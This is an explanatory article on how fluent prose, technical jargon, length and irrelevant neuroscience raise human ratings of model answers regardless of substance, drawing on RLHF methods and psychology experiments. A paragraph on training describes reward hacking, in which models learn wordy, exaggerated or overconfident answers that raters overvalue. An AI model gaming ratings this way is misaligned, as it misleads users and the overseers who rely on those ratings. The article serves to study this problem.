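# How fluent wording and technical jargon inflate human ratings of model answers

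## Ratings, preference data and the meaning of an inflated score

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. Developers judge its answers largely by asking people to rate them. Some raters are paid workers, and others are visitors to a public website. Their ratings are used to rank models on leaderboards and to train later models.

Raters often cannot check what they read. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines interact, for example, usually does not know the answer. Without help, such a reader can judge only how smoothly the prose reads, how technical and long it is, and how confident it sounds. These cues carry some information, since specialists use technical terms and thorough answers tend to be long, but a language model can produce all of them without sound content. Psychologists and AI researchers have therefore tested whether such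 wording raises ratings above what the content merits. Their results conflict, with technical terms raising the ratings of some answers and lowering those of others, and part of the conflict comes from how each study collected its ratings.

### How raters record a verdict

The simplest method is to score a single answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models with human judgements, gives a typical scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and 2 means partially correct but confusing or incomplete. Because the scale combines correctness and clarity in one number, a confusing answer with the right facts can get the same score as a clear answer with some wrong ones.

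For training, developers more often ask raters to choose between two answers to the same prompt. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. According to Lambert, developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each judgement to which answer won before training on it.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known public example. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes that the left one is better, the right one is better, they are tied, or both are bad. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons because they could not get a large crowd of strangers to grade by the same standard.

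*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined about 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, between models whose versions never changed. Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Voters had become harder to please but still favored the stronger model to the same degree. A test of wording that relies on absolute scores therefore has to collect scores for both wordings in the same period, or a shift in raters' standards will look like an effect of style.

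Comparisons have a blind spot of their own. The winning answer only has to beat the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

A third format asks raters to mark specific faults. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, defined ten error types, including factual error, repetition, irrelevance and refusal to answer, and had crowdworkers mark whether each was present. A separate group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Agreement between raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. A refusal is easy to recognize, but finding a false claim takes knowledge or a search. A rater who skips that work can judge only by how the text reads.

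### From votes to scores

Developers store comparisons as preference data: a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more careful in tone, and the record doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice.

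To turn many such choices into scores, analysts usually apply the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each competitor a score *r* and makes the probability of a win a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A wins about 73% of the time. If their scores are equal, A wins 50% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change these percentages, so votes can determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute level.

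Now suppose that technical wording adds 0.4 to an answer's score, whatever its content. If two answers have equal substance, the technical one wins 60% of the votes instead of 50%. An answer whose content puts it one point behind would win 27% of the time in plain words and 35% in technical ones. If both answers use technical wording, the bonus cancels and has no effect on the votes.

A leaderboard ranks whole models. Chiang and colleagues fit one score per model to all the votes, fixing one model's score at zero because only the differences between scores matter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that the published Arena Score is a normalised version of the result. Analysts can also add terms for length and formatting to the formula, which is called style control.

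A reward model applies the same formula to single answers. It is a language model modified to output one number for a prompt and an answer. The training penalty for each pair of answers is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

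Liu and colleagues describe a simplified version in which the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Fitting it is then a logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected answers. A feature that is more common in the chosen answers can get a positive weight whether or not it made those answers better. Technical vocabulary is easier to detect from text than factual accuracy.

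The reward model then replaces the human raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. However, optimisation pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overvalues. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and list wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers among its symptoms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even in a wrong answer. In this way, a bias that has little effect on any one rating can become part of how a model writes.

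### Four properties that tend to arrive together

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read. It depends on both the text and the reader. Familiar words and clear print raise it, and so does knowing the subject, so a paragraph that a cardiologist reads easily may be difficult for other readers. In work on language models, "fluency" often means correct grammar and spelling instead, and an answer that is fluent in this sense can still be very hard to read.

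Jargon means specialist terms that most readers of a text do not know. Assertiveness is how confidently a text states its claims, whether or not they are correct. Length is the amount of text.

A writer can in principle vary length, jargon and confidence separately, but they are hard to separate in practice. Hosking and colleagues found this when they gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, and in either a child's vocabulary or an expert's. Separate raters confirmed that the instructions worked, but answers in simple language also tended to seem less assertive, and cautious answers less complex. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% of answers to 24%, and the researchers had to set those answers aside. An experimenter who asks a model for "more technical language" may therefore also get more confidence, and sometimes a different answer.

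### What a test of inflation needs

A rating is inflated when wording raises it while the substance of the answer stays the same. High ratings for technical answers alone don't establish inflation, because the people and models that use technical terms may also know more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds against relying on correlations, which mix the effect of one feature with the effects of others that accompany it. They instead build pairs of answers that differ mainly in a single feature.

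In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the plain version is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." In the jargon version, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". Few readers would learn more from the jargon, but those who know that lipolysis is the breakdown of fat get a mechanism that the plain sentence leaves out. Experiments can only approximate equal content, some more closely than others. The researchers have a language model add the jargon and then rewrite that version in plain language. They compare the two rewrites so that any polish from the rewriting affects both.

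Under the Bradley–Terry model, each version in pairs like these should win half the votes if wording does not matter. A 60% share for the jargon version corresponds to the bonus of 0.4 in the earlier example. Side-by-side presentation may exaggerate the effect, though, because readers are more aware of how easy or hard a text is to read when it follows another than when they see it alone.

Whether a higher score is inflated also depends on what the raters were asked to judge. A clearly worded answer may deserve a higher score for helpfulness because it is easier to use, but it does not deserve a higher score for accuracy than an answer that states the same facts.

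The effect of wording may depend on how good the answer is, so an experiment should ideally also cross good and poor content with plain and technical wording, which gives four versions. Psychologists have used this 2 × 2 design for years. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) took their design from an earlier study by Weisberg and colleagues. One item concerns the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know what they know. The good explanation is that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge the knowledge of others, is circular because it only restates the finding. Each explanation appears with and without an irrelevant sentence about brain scans and the frontal lobe.

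The numbers below are invented. They show mean ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 under two different assumptions about what jargon does.

| Invented case | Poor answer, plain | Poor answer, jargon | Good answer, plain | Good answer, jargon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bonus | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Bonus for poor answers only | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Whether jargon adds half a point to every answer or a full point to poor answers only, its average effect over good and poor answers is half a point. A study that reported only that average would not distinguish the two cases. Subtracting the effect on poor answers from the effect on good ones does distinguish them. Statisticians call this difference the interaction, and it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 under the uniform bonus and 0 − 1.0 = −1.0 when only poor answers gain.

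The practical harm also depends on which answers get the bonus. Under a uniform bonus, a good and a poor answer that both use jargon stay two points apart, and the ratings are distorted only when a technical answer is compared with a plain one. If only poor answers get the bonus, the gap between good and poor technical answers shrinks from two points to one. Jargon could even raise the poor answer by a point and lower the good one by a point. Both would then average 4.0, and the ratings would no longer distinguish good technical answers from poor ones, even though the overall effect of jargon would be zero.

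The upper limit of the rating scale can falsely produce the pattern in the second row. If the good plain answer had averaged 6.8 out of 7, jargon could have added at most 0.2, and raters who liked technical terms equally in all answers would have seemed to reward them only in poor ones. In a sound test, good plain answers score far enough below the maximum for jargon to raise their ratings noticeably.

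### Why jargon is a puzzle

Jargon is harder to read than everyday words. If people favour text that feels easy, jargon should lower an answer's rating, and several experiments found that it does. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes one in which non-experts read medical arguments, either full of technical terms or with those terms translated into familiar words. They agreed more with the claims in the easy versions. *Don't dumb it down*, an article on jargon in messages about COVID-19, cites experiments in which jargon made readers more likely to resist the information, even when the text defined the terms.

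In other experiments, readers preferred technical text. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) collects studies from mathematics, neuroscience and other sciences in which readers found explanations with jargon more satisfying than equivalent ones without it, sometimes even when they did not know the terms. This preference should conflict with the preference for easy text, and neither set of studies explains on its own why one would outweigh the other.

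Cruz and Lombrozo noticed that in the earlier studies where jargon did well, researchers had mostly added it to weak explanations and asked how satisfying they were. In the studies where it did badly, researchers had mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible they were. When Cruz and Lombrozo varied these conditions themselves, jargon raised satisfaction only for circular explanations.

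## Easy reading mistaken for truth and for understanding

Much of the evidence that people favour easy text comes from experiments that did not involve jargon. Psychologists made single sentences easier to process by repeating them, printing them more clearly or making them rhyme, then tested whether people believed them more. A six-word sentence leaves little room for the content to change along with the wording, so these experiments test inflation more cleanly than most comparisons of whole answers.

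### Repetition, print and rhyme

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had college students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were true, such as that lithium is the lightest metal, and others were false, such as that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 (it was founded in 1949). Ratings rose for the statements repeated in every session, whether they were true or false, but did not change for the rest. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

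Researchers usually express the size of this effect as the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, written *d* or *g*. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled the early studies. Truth ratings for the same statement rose by about 0.4 between its first and second showing, and repeated statements scored about 0.5 higher than new ones in the same session. Part of the second figure may come from people believing new statements less when they appear beside familiar ones, for which Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, report some weak evidence.

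Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, re-examined the evidence using 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found significant effects in 96% of the published studies, and small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggested that published estimates might be too high. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a normal curve, a repeated statement gets a higher truth rating than a new one about 60% of the time.

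Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition made claims seem truer even to people who had the relevant knowledge or an incentive to be accurate. The effect was weaker for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary trivia (0.41), and repetition did not reliably make wildly implausible claims seem truer.

Repeated claims may seem true because people remember them and reasonably suppose that they came from a reliable source. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz ruled out that explanation in 1999 by varying only the colour of the text. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements that placed a city in a country, half of them about obscure cities (for instance, "Osorno is in Chile"). Some statements appeared on a white screen in easily readable blue or red, and others in paler colours. The students called the easily readable statements true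 more often. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, people judged the faint statements true about as often as chance and the clear ones more often than that, regardless of the facts. The effect was small, about 0.13, or roughly a third of the effect of repetition, and few experiments have followed it up.

Rhyme had a larger effect. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) took 30 obscure rhyming proverbs, such as "Woes unite foes", and used a synonym to break the rhyme ("Woes unite enemies"). Sixty students each read ten rhyming proverbs and twenty altered ones. They rated how accurately each one described human behaviour and how easy it was to understand, both on nine-point scales. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 for accuracy, compared with 5.15 and 5.33 for the two kinds of altered version. All 60 students said no when asked afterwards whether proverbs that rhyme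 are more accurate.

It is less clear that ease produced this gap, because the students found the rhyming versions no easier to understand (7.06, against 6.83 and 7.11). The rhymes may have felt easier in a way that a question about understanding does not measure, or the students may have liked the sound and let that affect their accuracy ratings. Another possibility is that some of the synonyms were clumsy, such as "loaners" for "lenders" in "Great spenders are bad lenders".

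### How ease gets credited to the claim

The usual explanation is that earlier exposure or clear print makes a sentence quicker to process, and the reader notices the ease but not its cause. When asked whether the sentence is true, the reader takes the ease as a sign that it is.

Response times fit this account. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* found that people read repeated items faster and were also more inclined to answer "true". In an older experiment by Begg and colleagues, which Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants heard statements from a man and a woman, and the experimenters told them that one of them was always false. Later, when participants had forgotten why the statements felt familiar, they still judged those from the false source true more often than statements they had never heard.

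The effect of easy reading also depends on what readers expect. In experiments by Whittlesea and Williams, people saw real words, easy nonsense words such as HENSION and awkward ones such as STOFWUS, and then had to say which items they had seen before. They processed the real words most easily, but among new items, they most often claimed to remember the easy nonsense words, presumably because people don't expect nonsense to read so smoothly. Hansen and colleagues similarly found that clear print raised belief in a statement most when it followed a run of less legible ones.

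Readers who know why a claim feels easy to read have no reason to attribute that ease to the claim itself. People guessing a city's population normally take a familiar name as a sign of size, but not with Chernobyl, because they know why they have heard of it. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested the same idea with rhyme in a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000). When they told participants to distinguish a proverb's poetic qualities from its meaning, the advantage of rhyme shrank.

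General warnings have worked less well than the instruction about rhyme, perhaps because they give people a reason to be careful without identifying which feeling to distrust. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies that warned people some statements might be false and studies that did not. The effect was 0.34 with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 without one. For warnings given before the final rating, it was 0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without.

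Giving people a different task worked better. Participants who judged the truth of each statement when they first saw it later showed an effect of 0.10, against 0.42 for those who did something unrelated and 0.47 for those who merely read. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that this protection held in contexts with either little or a lot of advertising. In some experiments it wore off after about two days. Raters who look for errors as they read may also be less swayed by polished prose, but these experiments do not quite test that. They measured the effect of familiarity at a second encounter, after people had judged truth at the first, whereas a rater normally sees an answer once.

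Fluency may not fully explain why repetition makes people believe a claim. Another explanation is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, and people believe claims that fit into a well-connected network. The two explanations are compatible and often predict the same results. For instance, both can explain why restating the gist of a claim in other words increases belief about as much as repeating it exactly.

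Most of these studies also asked only about truth. Familiarity raises liking and perceived importance as well, so a higher truth rating might reflect a generally favourable view of the statement. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tried to separate belief from this general favour by comparing truth ratings with ratings on other dimensions, in a simulated social network whose users were language models. The results depended on which model played the users, so it is doubtful that simulated people can stand in for real ones here. The distinction matters less when a rater gives one overall score, because belief and liking would both raise that score.

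### Long words, technical words and bad fonts

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether difficult wording makes readers judge a text's author less favorably. Most of the undergraduates he surveyed admitted to using complicated words to seem intelligent. In his first experiment, he replaced ordinary words in personal statements from graduate school applications with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. This made readers less willing to admit the applicant, whether the essay was good or bad. When he simplified the wording of a dissertation abstract, readers thought its author was more intelligent.

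In his fourth experiment, Oppenheimer left the words alone and used a font that was hard to read, and readers still rated the author as less intelligent. This largely answers the objection that the altered essays were worse as well as harder to read, because the longest synonym is often the wrong word. In the fifth, the page came from a printer that was plainly running out of toner. Readers could see why the text was difficult, and they overcorrected, rating the author as more intelligent than readers of a clean copy did. That fits the Chernobyl example, except that here knowing the cause reversed the effect instead of only cancelling it.

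A hard-to-read font can also affect what people think of the subject matter. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 30 experiments, describes one by Song and Schwarz in which participants read exercise instructions. Those who read them in an unclear font expected the exercise to take more time and skill, and were less willing to do it.

Hillary Shulman and colleagues used real technical terms in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020). They had 650 adults read paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue, with or without jargon. The jargon made the text harder to process, and people who read it reported less interest in science and less confidence that they understood it. Some of them could hover over a term to see a definition in the same words as the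 plain version, but the definitions did not remove these effects.

These results don't necessarily contradict the studies in which jargon made explanations more satisfying, because neither Shulman's readers nor Oppenheimer's were asked how well a passage explained something. A reader can feel excluded by a paragraph and still think it is good science. A technical term may also suggest an underlying mechanism in a way that a long everyday word does not.

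Making model answers harder to read is an unpromising way to make raters think harder about them. In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 students three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Students who saw the puzzles in a faint, hard-to-read font solved more of them, and the researchers argued that the difficulty had prompted more careful thought. But in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the original data with 16 replication attempts and found that the font slowed people down slightly but had no effect on the number of correct answers.

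### The feeling of having understood

Ease also affects how much people believe they have learned. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues showed students one of two short videos in which the same instructor gave the same explanation of why calico cats are nearly always female. In one video she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently, while in the other she hunched over her notes and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version predicted they would remember about twice as much as the other group predicted, but the two groups remembered about the same amount when tested.

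Written answers have no eye contact or posture, so the experiment applies to text only by analogy. It does show how much people's sense of learning can differ from their actual learning when the content is fixed. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that one reason, at least in subjects like physics, is that viewers who can follow what happens assume they also understand the underlying mechanism.

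The same paper connects this mistake to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener, and then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta.

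Explaining how one device works can lower people's confidence that they understand other devices too. In the first experiment in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 participants rated their understanding of six devices, explained one and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and for the other five. The result held in two further experiments that added a comparison group that explained nothing. So at least part of the drop is a general loss of confidence, and its size is a poor measure of how much people have discovered about gaps in their knowledge of the device they explained.

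The wording of the question may also affect ratings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people asked how a device works often answer the easier question of whether they know how to use it. A rater asked whether an answer "explains" something could make a similar substitution and reward the answer for being easy to follow.

Looking things up can inflate people's ratings of their own knowledge, even when fluent prose isn't the cause. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil had some participants search the internet for answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered without searching. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects, and those who had searched rated themselves higher. The researchers concluded that people mistake information they can look up for knowledge they already have.

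A chatbot combines easy access with a ready-made explanation. *Overconfidence without Understanding* separated the two in a study of 102 university students, who predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions and then wrote their explanations. One group first put the questions to a version of ChatGPT that gave prepared answers, a second received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. The chatbot group had the largest gap between predictions and later self-ratings, and its explanations were less accurate than those of the group that received the texts directly. Because both groups had the same text, fluent wording cannot explain the difference between them.

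Other experiments compare chatbots with search engines. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, asked 91 students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google. The chatbot users spent less mental effort but researched the topic in less depth. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from a model's summary developed shallower knowledge than people who used web search, even when the core facts were the same. The summary readers themselves reported that their knowledge was shallower, which suggests that smooth summaries do not always make readers overrate what they have learned.

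PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes research in which people solved logic problems with ChatGPT and misjudged how well they had done. Many pasted in the question and accepted the reply. The researchers suggest that fluent, instant explanations weaken people's usual signals that they might be wrong. That is plausible, but comparing ways of obtaining an explanation can't establish that fluency and speed have this effect. A direct test would give people smoother and rougher versions of the same model answer and check what they understood.

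### When ease is a fair guide to truth

It would be odd if people relied on ease so consistently and it never served them well. Reber and Unkelbach argue that it usually does. Let *t* be the share of fluent statements that are true, and *j* the share of fluent statements that a person judges true. If the person cannot otherwise tell true from false, the probability of a correct judgement is

$$P(\text{correct}) = t\,j + (1-t)(1-j)$$

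In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, 71 students judged repeated statements true about 59% of the time, so Reber and Unkelbach set *j*, the probability of judging a fluent statement true, at 0.6. For illustration, they suppose that *t*, the share of fluent statements people meet that are true, is 0.9. The probability of judging a fluent statement correctly is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, which is better than chance. If *j* is above 0.5, this probability exceeds 0.5 whenever *t* does.

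They did not measure *t* directly, but they give reasons to think it is high. Speakers mostly say what they believe. There are also many possible wrong figures for the height of the Great Pyramid and only one right one, so the right one should come up more often than any particular wrong one. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which giving repeated claims more credence improves accuracy when the source is credible but sometimes wrong.

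The argument is sound, but it does not show that fluency separates true statements from false ones. Reber and Unkelbach's result assumes that both become equally fluent once people have encountered them. All the accuracy comes from the fact that most of the statements are true, and someone who called every one of them true would score 90%. Fluency can help a rater choose between two answers only if right answers read more smoothly than wrong ones.

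The invented figures below show the difference. In each case, 70% of a model's answers are right. The last column covers pairs of one right and one wrong answer, where only one of the two reads smoothly.

| Invented case | Right answers that read smoothly | Wrong answers that read smoothly | Smooth answers that are right | Pairs in which the smooth answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness tracks accuracy | 80% | 40% | 82% | 86% |
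| Smoothness unrelated to accuracy | 95% | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| Wrong answers are smoother | 70% | 90% | 64% | 21% |

In the second case, a smooth answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the cue passes Reber and Unkelbach's test. But a rater who uses it to choose between a right answer and a wrong one will prefer the wrong one half the time. In the third case, most smooth answers are still right, but a rater who makes the same comparison will prefer the wrong answer more than half the time.

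The reasons for trusting familiar claims do not carry over well to the style of a single answer. True claims gain from repetition because repetition of false claims is spread across many alternatives, but a model can state a wrong height for the pyramid as smoothly as the right one. Reber and Unkelbach make an exception for advertising and political campaigns, which repeat claims to make people believe them. Coherence is a better reason to treat easy reading as a sign of truth. Contradictory statements cannot all be true, and experiments with groups of words suggest that people process coherent material more easily even when they do not notice the coherence. A reader who stumbles because two sentences in an answer conflict has noticed a real fault.

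People can also learn to distrust statements that are easy to read. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach showed participants statements they already knew to be true or false, such as that a day has 24 hours. For one group, he printed all the false statements in the clearer colours. When this group later judged claims they could not check, they more often believed the ones that were harder to read, and their distrust carried over to repeated claims. This learning depended on knowing which training statements were false, so raters who cannot check the answers they score get no such training from the work itself.

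## Irrelevant neuroscience in explanations

In many experiments, readers have rated an explanation higher when it included an extra sentence about the brain. A preference for easy text does not explain this, because the extra sentence makes the explanation longer and no easier to read. Deena Weisberg and four colleagues reported the effect in 2008 in *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, which gave the effect its name.

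### Novices, students and experts

The 2008 study used 18 findings from psychology, including the curse of knowledge. Each finding had a good explanation and a circular one, and each explanation was written with and without irrelevant neuroscience. The good explanation was usually the one researchers gave. For the curse of knowledge, the added neuroscience begins "Brain scans indicate that this 'curse' happens because of the frontal lobe brain circuitry" and then links this circuitry to self-knowledge. This gives a location in the brain but doesn't explain why knowing a fact should distort people's estimates of what others know.

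Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to 3. According to Väth and colleagues, the participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above circular ones. Among the novices, adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations and made no difference to the ratings of good ones.

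The students also rated circular explanations higher when they contained neuroscience, and it raised their ratings more than it raised the novices'. Taking a course in the subject evidently did not prevent this. But the students rated explanations both with and without neuroscience, while each novice and each expert saw only one kind, which may have enlarged the effect on the students.

The experts found circular explanations no more satisfying with neuroscience than without it, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it. Their lower ratings of the good explanations are not necessarily biased, because an irrelevant claim about causes is a fault in an explanation.

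*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) pointed out a weakness in the materials. The plain circular version restated the finding right after the word "because", so the circularity was easy to spot. The neuroscience version put the claim about the brain there instead and restated the finding afterwards in a separate sentence. Part of the gain may have come from this change in sentence structure.

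They therefore put the neuroscience in its own sentence at the end of the explanation. Among 91 students, it still raised ratings by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was similar for good and circular explanations, which conflicts with the 2008 result.

### Length and technical terms

The neuroscience versions in the 2008 study were always longer than the plain ones. To separate the effect of length from that of neuroscience, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, wrote a long and a short version of every explanation for four of the 18 findings. They padded the plain explanations with psychological filler and trimmed the neuroscience ones. More than 300 students and online workers each rated only long or only short explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without.

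Neuroscience raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34, and lengthening explanations with words that added nothing to them raised it from 0.12 to 0.34. The two effects were independent, so length does not account for the allure of neuroscience. There was no sign that neuroscience raised ratings of circular explanations more than ratings of good ones.

Another of their experiments tested whether the effect depends on technical vocabulary. One group read explanations that mentioned "brain scans" and a "visual area", and another read about "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe". Both groups gave average ratings of about 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience. Each group had about 85 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the technical terms. Even so, readers seem to respond mainly to any mention of the brain, whether or not they know the words.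 Studies of irrelevant neuroscience are therefore weak evidence about the effect of jargon itself.

In both experiments, adding neuroscience did little to raise ratings for explanations of one of the four findings, the attentional blink, which is a brief lapse in noticing things just after spotting a target. In that item, the brain claim was in a separate sentence from the explanation, and several participants wrote that it seemed unconnected to the finding. Separating the claim may have made its irrelevance easier to see, although it did not prevent a large gain in Fernandez-Duque's experiment.

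### Why the brain appeals

Neuroscience might impress readers simply because it is a prestigious science. To test this, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues ran three more experiments with other kinds of irrelevant sentence. For a finding about mentally rotating objects, the neuroscience sentence mentioned a circuit in the parietal and occipital lobes, the natural science sentence said that variation in a gene correlates with performance on the task, and the social science sentence was about industrialisation. The table shows how many points higher the average rating was with neuroscience than with each alternative.

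| Experiment | Students | Compared with no added sentence | Compared with social science | Compared with natural science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 0.88 | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 90 | 0.48 | 0.31 | not tested |
| 3 | 96 | not tested | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 108 | not tested | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Prestige does not explain these results. The students admired the natural sciences much more than the social sciences, but explanations with natural science sentences scored only 0.20 points higher than those with social science sentences in the third experiment, and 0.07 points lower in the fourth. Better writing does not explain the results either, because another 39 students who judged the sentences without the explanations rated the natural science ones at least as highly as the neuroscience ones.

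The students also solved logic puzzles. Those who did well were often better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but they were about as susceptible to irrelevant neuroscience as everyone else. A test of general reasoning would therefore not reliably identify raters who resist it.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concluded that people think of the brain as the engine of the mind, and so accept facts about it as explanations of behaviour. They acknowledged that relevance can legitimately count towards an argument's quality. If so, some of the higher ratings may be deserved, since brain activity is more closely connected to mental rotation than industrialisation is, even when the sentence explains nothing.

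More broadly, people may like any explanation that refers to smaller parts or more basic processes. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, ranked six sciences, from social science at the top through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. They added irrelevant detail to explanations in each field, taken from the field below or, for physics, from more basic physics. One question was why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are near. The good explanation was that they are defending territory, and the bad one was that they often do this in the mating season. Both could end with a remark that aggressive behaviour goes with high testosterone. The versions differed in length by at most four words.

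Among 259 participants, the lower-level detail raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26. Online workers rated bad explanations 0.99 with the detail and 0.52 without it, but rated good explanations about the same (1.80 with it and 1.71 without). Ratings of good explanations were well below the maximum of 3, so the limit of the scale probably did not cause this pattern. The students in the sample did not show this pattern.

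The effect was clearest when neuroscience was added to psychology. It was only marginally significant for the four sciences below psychology, and it reversed for social science, where adding psychology lowered the average from 1.13 to 0.90. A general liking for lower-level science cannot explain that reversal, but a low opinion of psychology might.

If people mainly value detail from the next level down, that would also explain why genetics and physics did little to raise the ratings of Fernandez-Duque's psychological explanations. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, found some support for this when they asked 82 people which methods would help answer various research questions. Participants generally chose methods from the field in question or the one immediately below it. The researchers noted a possible objection to the earlier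 ratings, that the added details may have improved the explanations in some way even though experts had judged that the details explained nothing.

The robustness of the broader preference is also uncertain. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce it in three preregistered online experiments, even though they used similar and sometimes identical materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time. Another account comes from experiments on jargon itself, where technical terms seem to fill the gap in a circular explanation.

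### A meaningless equation

Mathematics can have a similar effect on people with advanced degrees. For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people who had a master's degree or doctorate and experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two studies, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of each study from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence presented an equation describing "sequential effects", which neither abstract mentioned.

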